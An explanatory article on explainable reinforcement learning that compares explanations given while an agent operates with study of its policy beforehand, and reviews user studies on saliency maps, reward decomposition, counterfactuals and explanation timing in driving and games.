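# How people learn what a reinforcement-learning agent will do: explanations during operation and study beforehand

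## What a user needs to know about an agent's policy

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards that depend on what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers have used the method for games, robotics and simulated driving. Training produces a policy, or rule for acting, which is usually stored in a neural network, and people cannot simply read it from the network's numbers. Explainable reinforcement learning is research that aims to make such agents understandable. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the recent interest to a project on explainable AI at DARPA, the research agency of the US military. They worry that people who do not understand an agent will find it hard to intervene when they should,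 or to trust it to act safely.

The people who need to know what a reinforcement-learning agent will do include the engineer who approves it for use, the operator who supervises it and the passenger in the car it drives. They can learn this while the agent acts, from explanations of its decisions, or beforehand, by studying its behaviour.

### A car with one bad lane

An agent driving a car on a simulated four-lane highway might drive well in three of the lanes but only ever accelerate in the leftmost one, whatever the traffic. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) built a similar car for an experiment on when people take the wheel.

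The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states. A state is the agent's situation at one moment, which here includes the car's lane, its speed and the positions of nearby cars. A is the set of actions, such as accelerating, braking and changing lane. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. R(s, a) is the reward, which the designer chooses, for example one point for every step of safe driving and minus a hundred for a crash. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

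A policy, π, is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or its probabilities over actions. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes the action now and follows the policy afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | first state s, first action a ]

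Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the car is in the leftmost lane, closing on a slow truck. If it brakes and drives competently from then on, it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it accelerates and this makes a crash on the third step unavoidable, it collects 1 + 0.9 − 81 = −79.1. On an empty road, the totals for the same two actions might differ by a fraction of a point. Researchers call a state critical when the choice of action matters so much that the policy strongly prefers one or a few actions. However, a trained agent only has estimates of its Q-values, and these may be no better than its driving.

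Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that learning spreads a delayed reward back over the actions that led to it. The finished policy ranks one action above another but doesn't record why, so anyone who wants the reasons has to reconstruct them.

### The mental model and the decisions that rest on it

People who deal with an agent form beliefs about what it does. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses "mental model" to mean a user's understanding of the AI system. When an agent acts step after step, the part of this understanding that matters is what lets the user predict its actions. The paper lists questions that prompt people to seek an explanation, including "What will it do next?" and "What do I do if it gets it wrong?"

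The most basic use of a mental model is to predict the agent's next action, such as whether a self-driving car will brake for a truck. An engineer deciding whether to deploy the car needs to judge how well it will drive on all the roads where it will be used. A driver deciding when to take over, which means suspending the agent and acting in its place, needs to predict what it will do in the next few seconds. Taking over makes sense only if the agent is about to do worse than the driver would, and by enough to justify the interruption.

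These decisions call for different knowledge. An engineer could correctly reject the car on its crash rate alone, without learning that all the crashes happen in one lane. A driver has to know which lane it is to grab the wheel on entering it. The driver needs what researchers call appropriate trust, which means relying on the agent where it performs well and not where it performs badly. Menkes and colleagues observe that people without appropriate trust either intervene too little and let errors through, or intervene needlessly and lose the benefit of having an agent.

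### Two families, divided by when the user learns

While the car is moving, a display could announce that it is about to accelerate and explain why. This is online explanation, the information a user receives about the agent's decisions while the agent is operating. The driver could instead spend an hour beforehand watching clips of the car in each lane, or asking to see how it behaves behind a truck. This is offline introspection, the user's study of a policy outside live operation, usually before deployment.

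The field has not adopted these names as a pair. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) call for a unified taxonomy and list when to communicate an explanation as an open question. The closest existing division is between "debugging" and "teaming", which Gyevnar and Towers (2025) propose in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Debugging covers checks before deployment and fault investigations after it, while teaming covers explanations that people use during deployment to coordinate with an agent. An investigator who studies last week's crash is also doing offline introspection, because the car is not operating while the investigator learns about it.

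Both labels have other uses. In reinforcement learning, "online" and "offline" normally describe whether an agent gathers its training data by acting or learns from data collected earlier, as in Hugging Face's course page *Offline vs. Online Reinforcement Learning*. Either kind of agent can come with either kind of explanation. Sequeira and Gervasio use "introspection" for an analysis that the agent's software runs on its own history, such as counting how often it visited each state, to pick out moments worth showing. In offline introspection, the user does the inspecting, perhaps with the help of such an analysis.

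Most of the literature sorts explanations by scope instead. A local explanation concerns one decision in one state, and a global explanation describes how the policy behaves across many states. Scope is only loosely related to whether the user receives the explanation during operation. Nobody can study a summary of a whole policy while a truck is getting closer, but a local explanation can also be studied offline. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool by other researchers that lets the user play a long recording of the agent, pause it anywhere and ask about the choice of action at that moment. Conversely, a dashboard warning during a drive that the car is weak in the leftmost lane would be a global explanation.

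Explanations also differ in who controls them. Amitai and colleagues criticise most methods as static, because researchers choose both the question and the form of the answer. Interactive methods let the user ask questions and follow them up. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) borrows a related distinction from teaching. In "direct" instruction an algorithm chooses which examples of behaviour to show, and in "indirect" instruction the user chooses by asking what the agent does in a particular state. The two distinctions are not the same, since a quiz is interactive even when an algorithm picks the questions. Who chooses matters a good deal for safety. A user who never thinks to ask about the leftmost lane will not see what the agent does there, and an algorithm will show it only if its selection rule favours such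 states.

### Scoring a mental model

Qian and Unhelkar measure a user's knowledge of a policy as the share of states in which the user expects the right action:

K = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π_agent(s) = π_user(s)]

Here |S| is the number of states, the sum runs over all of them, and π_user(s) is the action the user expects in state s. The bracket is 1 when the expectation is right and 0 when it is wrong. K ranges from 0, when the user is wrong in every state, to 1, when the user's mental model is accurate in every state.

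K is flawed because it counts every state equally. Suppose a highway is divided into twenty states, one of which is "leftmost lane, slow truck ahead". A user who correctly predicts the car's action in the other nineteen, but wrongly expects it to brake in this one, has a K of 95% and would still be unprepared when the car accelerates into the truck.

Weighting each state by how often it occurs is an obvious first repair. Menkes and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal of this kind for choosing examples, and object that common states may not matter: a car alone on an open road that changes lanes for no reason does little harm, however much of the journey it spends there. On the highway, frequency alone makes the score more misleading still. If the truck state takes up 1% of driving time, the user who misses it now scores 99%. The weights need a second factor, for what is at stake:

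K_w = Σ d(s) c(s) 1[π_agent(s) = π_user(s)] / Σ d(s) c(s)

In this version, d(s) is how often the state occurs in use and c(s) is how harmful a wrong expectation is there. As an invented example, suppose c(s) is 1 in each ordinary state and 500 in the truck state, and the ordinary states share the remaining 99% of driving time equally.

| User | K | Weighted by frequency | Weighted by frequency and stakes |
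|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong only about the truck state | 95% | 99% | 17% |
| Wrong about nine ordinary states | 55% | 53% | 92% |

The second user has a patchy idea of how the car drives and is much the safer person to have at the wheel.

However, a person setting the weights will give the leftmost lane a high cost only if they already suspect a problem there, and costs computed from the agent's own Q-values will repeat the agent's mistakes. The frequencies also change if the car moves to busier roads.

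Researchers can't quiz a person on every state. In Qian and Unhelkar's study, one robot, which sorts recycling, has about 80,000 states. Their exam had twenty questions per robot, ten drawn at random and ten chosen by the researchers from their knowledge of the robot. Only the hand-picked questions make any allowance for how important a state is. If one state in twenty is dangerous, ten random questions will miss every dangerous state about 60% of the time.

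### What studies with people measure

Many papers on explainable reinforcement learning include no user study. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers in the field, of which 16 included one. Existing user studies measure quite different things.

Action prediction, in which a participant sees a state and says what the agent will do, stays closest to K. Gyevnar and Towers like it because the answers are easy to check and it works in any environment, but they note that some actions are easy to guess and that one action in a sequence of hundreds reveals little about where the agent is heading. Explanations in this test also cannot state the next action, which may be what a driver wants to hear. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and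 colleagues (2021) test a longer stretch of behaviour by showing participants three videos that continue from the same point and asking which one the agent produced.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the score, and Hoffman and colleagues ask researchers to justify that choice. They also recommend asking participants for their confidence and their reasons. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, favour interviews after the predictions to study mental models. Separate scores for different kinds of question also help, because a single average could hide a weakness in one kind. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which deals with teams of agents, reports correct predictions separately for questions about why a task failed and questions about what could happen next.

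Goal identification means working out what the agent is trying to achieve. Towers and colleagues trained four agents on the video game Ms. Pacman with different reward functions, one of which rewarded the agent for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 participants explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal the agent was pursuing in each case. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Participants were correct 53.0% of the time when the explanation was a video of a similar moment from the agent's training, and 34.9%, 28.7% and 22.5% of the time with the other three kinds of explanation.

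This measure can show whether someone understands an agent's long-run purpose, which action prediction largely misses. But knowing the goal predicts behaviour only as far as the agent is good at pursuing it. A person who correctly believes that the highway car aims to go fast without crashing will expect it to brake for the truck, even if a flaw in its policy means it won't.

For the deployment decision, Frost and colleagues ask people whether the agent will succeed or fail from a new starting point, and other researchers ask them which of two agents is better. A person can pick the better agent through a sound overall comparison or by guessing, which is right half the time, so a correct choice doesn't show that they know where that agent fails.

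Asking people when they would take over from the agent is the test closest to what a supervisor does. Menkes and colleagues show participants two paused driving scenes and ask in which one they would take control. The answer can reveal whether participants recognise the agent's weak spots, but it also reflects what they think of their own driving. Good control does not prove good understanding either. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which operators ran a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. Similarly, Gyevnar and Towers warn that a person and an agent can achieve a good joint score without any explanation, and they recommend a comparison group that receives none.

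Self-report is the easiest measure to collect and a very common one. Studies often use a questionnaire of the kind Hoffman and colleagues wrote, in which people rate whether an explanation is understandable, satisfying and detailed enough. *CausalXRL* (2026) had participants rate similar statements, along with one about their confidence in how the agents would act, and took the high ratings for its explanations of single decisions to mean that people found them highly effective.

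Ratings of that kind are a poor measure of what people have learned. In the Ms. Pacman study, participants rated their understanding almost equally for the training video and for a plain sentence stating the agent's next action (3.56 and 3.50 out of 5), but they identified the goal 53.0% of the time with the video and 28.7% with the sentence. Confidence in individual answers rose with accuracy for the video but fell with accuracy for the sentence, where answers marked "very confident" were right only 20.8% of the time. Self-report can still show whether people would choose to use an explanation. Comparing it with an objective score also reveals overconfidence, which matters because a driver who is sure that the car will brake is in more danger than one who knows that he cannot tell.

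## Explaining a single decision

A passenger whose car accelerates towards a slow truck might ask whether the car detected the truck, how speeding up would increase its reward, or why it didn't brake. Researchers have built separate methods for answering these questions. Some need only the trained policy, while others need a simulator or extra records saved during training.

### Which parts of the scene mattered

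An engineer can use a saliency map to find out whether the truck affected the decision. This is a heat map over the agent's input that marks the regions with the most influence on its output. In the common perturbation method, a program blurs or masks a small region of the current image, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. It repeats this across the image and colours each region by the size of the change. Other methods use the network's gradients to calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

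A bright patch over the truck would mean that the car's preferences among its actions depend heavily on that part of the image. The patch wouldn't show whether the truck shifts those preferences towards accelerating or braking, because a large change in either direction looks the same.

Blurring also produces images that the agent never met in training, and its response to them may mean little. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, altered whole objects in a strategy game instead. Their program turned a friendly unit into an enemy, for example, or changed its health by 30%, and measured the effect on the Q-value:

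saliency of unit u = | Q(s with u altered, a) − Q(s, a) |

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) object to how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty claims went beyond naming what the agent focused on and offered an explanation of its behaviour, but only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some of the others were untestable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

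Atrey and colleagues ran one of their tests on Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and one agent's map was bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues then shifted the bricks sideways, tunnel included. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel and kept about the same brightness. It faded when the tunnel moved left and brightened when it moved right. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, enemies near the player seemed brighter than distant ones, as if the agent were watching for danger. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer did not make them brighter.

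Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps for finding hypotheses, and another of their tests best supports this use. The Amidar map was persistently bright over the displayed score, which a player doesn't need to read. When the researchers changed the score, the agent collected less reward, so the map had shown a real dependence that few people would have thought to look for. The map could not show how the agent used the score, because the brightness stayed much the same under changes that hurt the agent's performance to very different degrees. Anderson and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which saliency maps helped people without AI training recognise agents that relied on hint pixels added to the screen.

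An engineer can follow up a suspicious patch with an experiment, but a driver has no time to. A bright patch over the truck could falsely reassure the driver, because the car may respond to the truck by accelerating.

### Splitting the expected reward

Designers often build a reward from several parts. A highway car might earn points for speed and for keeping right, and lose them for crashing. Reward decomposition keeps these parts separate. During training, the agent learns one Q-value for each reward type c, and the ordinary Q-value is their sum:

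Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

In Anderson and colleagues' version, the agent updates every part after each step, moving it towards the reward of that type that it has just received plus its estimate of what will follow:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [ R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. All the parts use the same next action a′, so they add up to the total value of a single course of behaviour.

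The user sees a bar for each reward type under each action. Suppose that the car is in the second lane from the left, behind a slow truck, with a gap in the leftmost lane. Its estimates, in invented numbers, might be:

| Reward type | Move left | Stay behind the truck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6.0 | 3.5 | +2.5 |
| Keeping right | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Crashes | −1.3 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
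| Total | 5.5 | 4.8 | +0.7 |

The totals show only that moving left scores slightly higher. The bars show that the 2.5 points predicted from extra speed outweigh the greater risk of crashing and the points lost by not keeping right. A passenger who would rather arrive late than take that risk can then see that the car weighs speed against safety differently than they would.

However, the bars show what the agent has learned to expect, which can be wrong. If the car only ever accelerates in the leftmost lane, the true crash figure for moving left could be far worse than −1.3, and the bars would make a dangerous manoeuvre look like a reasonable trade-off. The agent in Anderson and colleagues' game instead overestimated harm. Its bars showed heavy expected penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random, including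 firing on its own side, and its estimates still included the resulting penalties after the random actions had stopped.

A single bar also hides when the reward would arrive. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 100 for crashing, a crash bar of −1.3 could mean a 1.6% chance of a crash on the third step or a nearly 10% chance of one on the twentieth. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time instead. Their agent lists the discounted reward it expects at each of the next N steps, plus one figure for everything later:

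Q(s, a) = E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + … + γᴺ⁻¹E[R_N] + (all later rewards)

In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth four points or down along a row of four one-point coins. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are similar, at 3.26 for the chest and 3.52 for the coins. Listing the discounted reward at each time step gives [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] for the chest and [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] for the coins, which shows that the drone is choosing between one late reward and several earlier ones.

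When every reward is worth either zero or one point, the expected reward at a step, before discounting, is the probability of receiving it. A Space Invaders agent assigned high probabilities to rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead, but its predictions were less certain about the timing of later ones. Subtracting one action's list of expected rewards from another's shows what the choice changes. In the submarine game Seaquest, firing at once brought a reward slightly earlier than waiting, but the two lists then converged, so the decision hardly mattered.

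*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines both kinds of split by estimating each type of reward at each future step. A display in the car could then show whether a crash is imminent or further off.

An agent has to learn these separate estimates, so the methods cannot explain an existing policy without further training. Towers and colleagues retrained agents for three Atari games, using the originals as teachers, and the new agents scored about as well as the originals. But the explanations describe the new agents, which may still act differently from the old ones in some states.

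### Following an action to its consequences

An explanation in points means little to a passenger who thinks about cars and gaps. A causal model links the agent's actions to quantities in the world, and those quantities to the agent's goals. On the highway, accelerating raises the car's speed, which shortens the gap to the truck, which makes a crash more likely. To explain why the car braked, a program can follow the chain from braking to the goal and turn it into a sentence about keeping a safe gap. It can explain why the car didn't accelerate by comparing the chain for braking with the chain for accelerating.

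Madumal and colleagues used a causal model to explain an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II in this way. Their 120 participants did better with these explanations than with the alternatives. As Towers and colleagues point out, people had to write the model by hand. The explanations can therefore contain only what its designers thought to include. If they left out the effect of the lane on the car's behaviour, the explanation will attribute the acceleration to traffic and never mention the lane.

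Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, do without a hand-written model by recording which future states the agent's Q-values depend on. For each state and action they keep a table, H, which they call a belief map. It holds the expected number of future visits to every state and action, with later visits discounted. Each time the agent updates a Q-value, it makes a matching update to H:

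Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ]

Here a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, and 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current state and action. If both tables start at zero, the agent's Q-value is exactly the sum of each expected visit multiplied by its reward. The user sees a map of where the agent expects to go, such as a taxi's likely route to its passenger and then to the destination.

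Yau and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably reconstruct this map from a finished agent's Q-values. In their proof, two routes lead to the same reward of 2, so the Q-value at the start is 2 whichever route the agent will take. Running the finished policy in a simulator shows its behaviour, but this may differ from what the agent learned to expect, and the difference can expose a fault. For example, a blackjack agent trained on too little data stopped drawing cards early because it overestimated how often it would go bust.

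That kind of diagnosis is more useful to an engineer than to a driver, who mainly needs to know what the car will do. The method also works best on small problems. The full set of belief maps grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs, and the guarantee of an exact match no longer holds when neural networks replace the tables.

### Comparing the action with an alternative

The passenger who asks why the car accelerated probably expected it to brake. Contrastive explanations address that expectation by comparing the agent's choice with another one. In a method that van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) propose in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, a user can ask why a simulated agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The program turns the user's alternative into a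 second policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user named:

Q_alternative(s, a) = Q_agent(s, a) + Q_user(s, a)

Near the present state, the bonus is large enough to override the agent's own choice, but it fades with distance, so the agent eventually returns to its normal behaviour. The program then simulates both policies, translates the results into terms such as "next to a trap", and reports the consequences that occur under only one of them. In a pilot survey, 82 people tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action. The survey measured only their preferences, not whether either kind of explanation would help them predict the agent.

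*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents the comparison as a video. Its program, COViz, copies a highway simulation at the current state, forces the car to take its second-best action once, and then lets the normal policy drive for a few more steps. The user watches both futures in one clip, where a red rectangle represents the car that took the alternative.

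Forcing only one action is a serious limitation. If the car always accelerates in the leftmost lane, braking once only delays the collision, and the clip would make it look as if braking doesn't help. Amitai and colleagues found a milder form of this problem: in some states the car returned to its original path right after the forced action, which made the two futures almost identical.

The test of COViz used three cars trained with different rewards for speed, changing lanes and driving in the rightmost lane. Participants judged which of two rewards had more weight for each car. In the first study, with 115 people, those who saw both COViz and reward bars got 64% of the comparisons right, against 45% with the bars alone, 42% with COViz alone and 31% with neither. In a second study, 49 people used all three kinds of explanation and scored 63% with both, 48% with the bars alone and 40% with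 COViz alone. If each question was a choice between two rewards, guessing would score 50%, so the advantage of the combination is better evidence than the absolute scores. However, 26 of the 49 ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked COViz alone first.

Experiential explanations put the comparison into words. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. It learns from the agent's own training experience but receives only the size of its own kind of reward, without the plus or minus sign:

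U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

The value is high wherever that source of reward strongly attracts or repels the agent. When a user asks why a robot didn't go up, a program simulates both routes and compares the average influence of each source along them. It might answer that going up would take the robot past some dangerous stairs and that "going down feels safer", although "feels" here refers only to a comparison of averages.

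Alabdulkarim and colleagues asked 81 participants to predict which way an agent would go around obstacles in a grid. They set up the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, then gave three of the four groups an explanation and tested everyone on two more rounds. With experiential explanations, 18 of 21 people were right both times, compared with 11 of 20 who received no explanation, 12 of 19 who saw a heat map of the agent's values and 14 of 21 who saw numerical Q-values. Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The task suited the method, because the experiential explanation named the dangerous kind of object and participants needed to know little else.

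Influence predictors are separate from the policy, so their outputs can differ from its choices. Combining those outputs reproduced the agent's choice 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was strong. The method also needs a simulator or a world model (a learned model that predicts how the surroundings change after each action). If a world model mispredicts how trucks move, the alternative future it generates will be wrong too.

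Another kind of contrast changes the situation instead of the action, to show what would have had to be different for the car to brake. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe work by Olson and colleagues, and later by Huber and colleagues, in which a generative model alters the agent's input just enough that the agent chooses a different action. For the highway car, the result might be an image of the same truck and the same gap, one lane to the right. That image would point directly to the fault, which a comparison of accelerating and braking might not do.

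### What people learned in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues compared saliency maps and reward bars in an experiment with 124 participants at Oregon State University, none of whom was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course. Four groups saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants and had to attack one object at a time. It gained points when enemies took damage and lost them when it or its allies did.

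The game paused at each of 14 decisions, and participants studied the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down their reasons. They then saw the agent's choice and the explanation of it. They had up to 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. Their predictions therefore measure what they had learned from explanations of earlier decisions. Since nobody watched the agent live, the experiment provides little evidence about how well a driver could use a saliency map in a moving car.

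At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave each description up to 100 points for covering four basic ideas, then added or subtracted small amounts for details. The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group, which had neither (p = 0.005), and the published analysis implies a gap of about 23 points. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. Across all groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher on average than people who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the evidence for an advantage from saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

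Reward bars also revealed a fault that was not visible in the agent's actions. The agent overestimated the damage it would do to its own side. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to destruction, ten had seen saliency maps. This is weaker evidence that the maps helped, since about half of all participants had seen them.

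The participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Those who saw reward bars reported more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). Those who saw both felt more time pressure than the separate effects of the bars and the maps would predict, even though the game was paused.

Better descriptions of the agent did not reliably lead to better predictions. No group became more accurate over the 14 decisions, and each group, including the one without explanations, was the most accurate at several of them. At the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions, the group without explanations was the most accurate and the group with both kinds was the least. At the sixth, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Another, who had seen both kinds, tried to consider the agent's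 own health, which side each object was on and the enemies' health, and predicted the wrong target.

Reward bars seemed to help participants predict the agent's decisions about enemy tanks. Many participants expected the agent to destroy a tank that was threatening a friendly city, but the agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy on the map. None of its six reward types covered damage to tanks, so people who studied the bars could work out that attacking a tank earned no reward. The fourth decision involved a threatening tank, and about two-thirds of the 19 participants who predicted it correctly had seen the bars.

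The group given both explanations may have been less accurate because it had more saliency maps to look through, rather than because the explanations were combined. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this group had four rows of maps, while the group with only saliency maps had one. A combination worked best in the COViz studies, but the task there was easier because participants could look back at the explanations while answering and were judging the car's priorities, which reward bars show almost directly.

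### Recognising the agent's goal

For the Ms. Pacman study, Towers and colleagues selected 20 moments from the game. For each moment and each of the four agents, they generated four types of explanation. Every participant answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct goal (chance: 25%) | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
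| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Participants did better than chance on all four goals only with the video, scoring from 40.5% for the agent that ate dots to 69.3% for the one that pursued energy pills and ghosts. With the list of expected rewards from the temporal method above, they recognised the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards, but did little better than chance on the other three.

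The saliency map misled participants, whose most common answer was wrong for every goal. When the agent was trying to lose a life, they most often thought it was eating dots. This fits Atrey and colleagues' warning that people come up with their own explanations for why a region is bright.

Participants' self-reported understanding did not match their accuracy for these two explanations either. They rated the list of expected rewards lowest, although it led to the second-highest accuracy. People who were very confident about a saliency map answered correctly about as often as someone guessing.

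The test had only four questions per explanation, and some participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing. It also measured only how well participants identified goals, so the sentence could still be useful, despite its low score, to a driver whose car is about to accelerate into a truck.

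## When to explain while the agent is running

An announcement that the car is about to accelerate helps a driver only if it comes before the car accelerates. If the car announces every small change of speed, the driver may stop listening before an important announcement comes. Designers of online explanations therefore have to decide what triggers an explanation, how much it contains, and whether it comes before, during or after the action.

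### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Human-factors researchers call a person's grasp of what is going on around them situation awareness, and divide it into three levels. Perceiving means noticing what is there, such as the truck and the car's own lane. Understanding means knowing what it means, which for a supervisor includes knowing how the agent chooses its actions. Projecting means predicting what will happen next. A driver could see the truck and know that the car prioritizes speed, but still fail to predict that the car won't brake.

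In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested which levels different displays improve. Their agent, a teammate in the building game Minecraft, chose its actions with small hand-written decision trees, not a learned policy. Each of 48 participants watched about ten minutes of play with no explanation, ten with a short phrase stating what the trees had just decided, and ten with the trees displayed and their active branches highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted with questions about all three levels. To test projecting, they asked what the agent would do next or what it would do in a changed situation.

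Neither display improved perceiving, probably because participants could already see what both players saw. Both improved understanding, but only the trees significantly improved projecting. A phrase gives the current decision, while a tree also shows what would have led to a different one. However, these trees had only four outcomes each, and it would be much harder to reduce a neural network that drives a car to something so readable.

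Passengers usually can't see what their car has detected, so a display that shows them may help them more than it helped the Minecraft players. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested such displays in real vehicles on the road. Showing what the vehicle had detected made passengers feel safer and improved their situation awareness without adding to their mental burden, even when the display gave no reasons for the vehicle's actions. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), which designed explanations around the three levels, concluded that they helped drivers orient themselves in unexpected situations.

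A display can also directly help people predict what will happen by estimating whether the agent will succeed. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, propose this for a simulated robot that arranges blocks on a table. Small programs check whether the assumptions behind the robot's decisions hold, and a model trained on 47 earlier attempts converts the results into a probability of success. In one trial, the report showed a probability of about 5%, which would rise to 75% if the assumption "setup grippable" held. Soon afterwards it did hold, and the estimate rose to about 75%. Labels like "setup grippable" mean little to anyone but the robot's designers, who have not yet tested the reports on users.

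| Display | Level it serves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the vehicle has detected | Perceiving | Road test with passengers (Kim and colleagues) |
| Short phrase about the current decision | Understanding | Quiz answers (Paleja and colleagues) |
| Decision tree | Understanding, projecting | Quiz answers (Paleja and colleagues) |
| Probability of success | Understanding, projecting | Designers' own judgement (Cao and colleagues) |

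### Before or after the action

An explanation given after a car brakes can help a passenger understand why it braked, but not predict the braking. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations given before and after a car acted, using a driving simulator. The car drove itself, and each of 32 participants took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each. On one drive the car explained nothing. On the others, a voice explained each action seven seconds beforehand, explained it within a second afterwards, or gave the reason and then asked for permission to act. A typical advance message was "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."

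Participants rated the car significantly more trustworthy when it explained itself in advance than when it gave no explanation (p = 0.013), explained itself late (p = 0.018) or asked for permission (p = 0.04). When Du and colleagues averaged the ratings for early and late explanations, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives. Being able to refuse an action did not raise trust ratings, perhaps because participants thought the car that asked for permission was less intelligent than the one that announced its plans. Yet when participants ranked the four drives by trust, they placed the permission and advance-explanation drives about equally.

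The car in this experiment always behaved reasonably and the participants never had to take over, so more trust was the right response. The experiment can't show whether an early explanation would help someone distrust a car that is about to make a mistake. The events also differed somewhat between drives. For example, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle in the drive with advance explanations, while in the drive with late ones it swerved around a truck that had stopped abruptly. The swerve may have been more alarming regardless of what the voice said.

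Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan's news service that "explanations after the fact don't seem to do much." That fairly describes their effect on trust, but such explanations may still teach people something. Du and colleagues describe an earlier study by Körber and colleagues in which an explanation given after the car had asked the driver to take over did not raise trust but made people feel they understood the system better. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment on AI systems in which early explanations helped people anticipate bias and late ones helped them make sense of it afterwards. People who received both judged more accurately how far to trust the system.

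Bairy and colleagues also tried to find out how early a very short message has to come. Seventeen people played a game in which a colour word told them which coins to collect, and they took 2.58 seconds on average to act on it. The researchers see this as support for the three-second window their earlier model predicted. But many responses could have taken longer than the average, and in a simpler warm-up task the average for one of the four arrow keys was 3.16 seconds. The study also didn't vary how early the word appeared. Three seconds is best read as a rough minimum for a practised one-word cue, and a driver who has to understand a reason and check it against the road would need longer.

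### Which moments deserve an explanation

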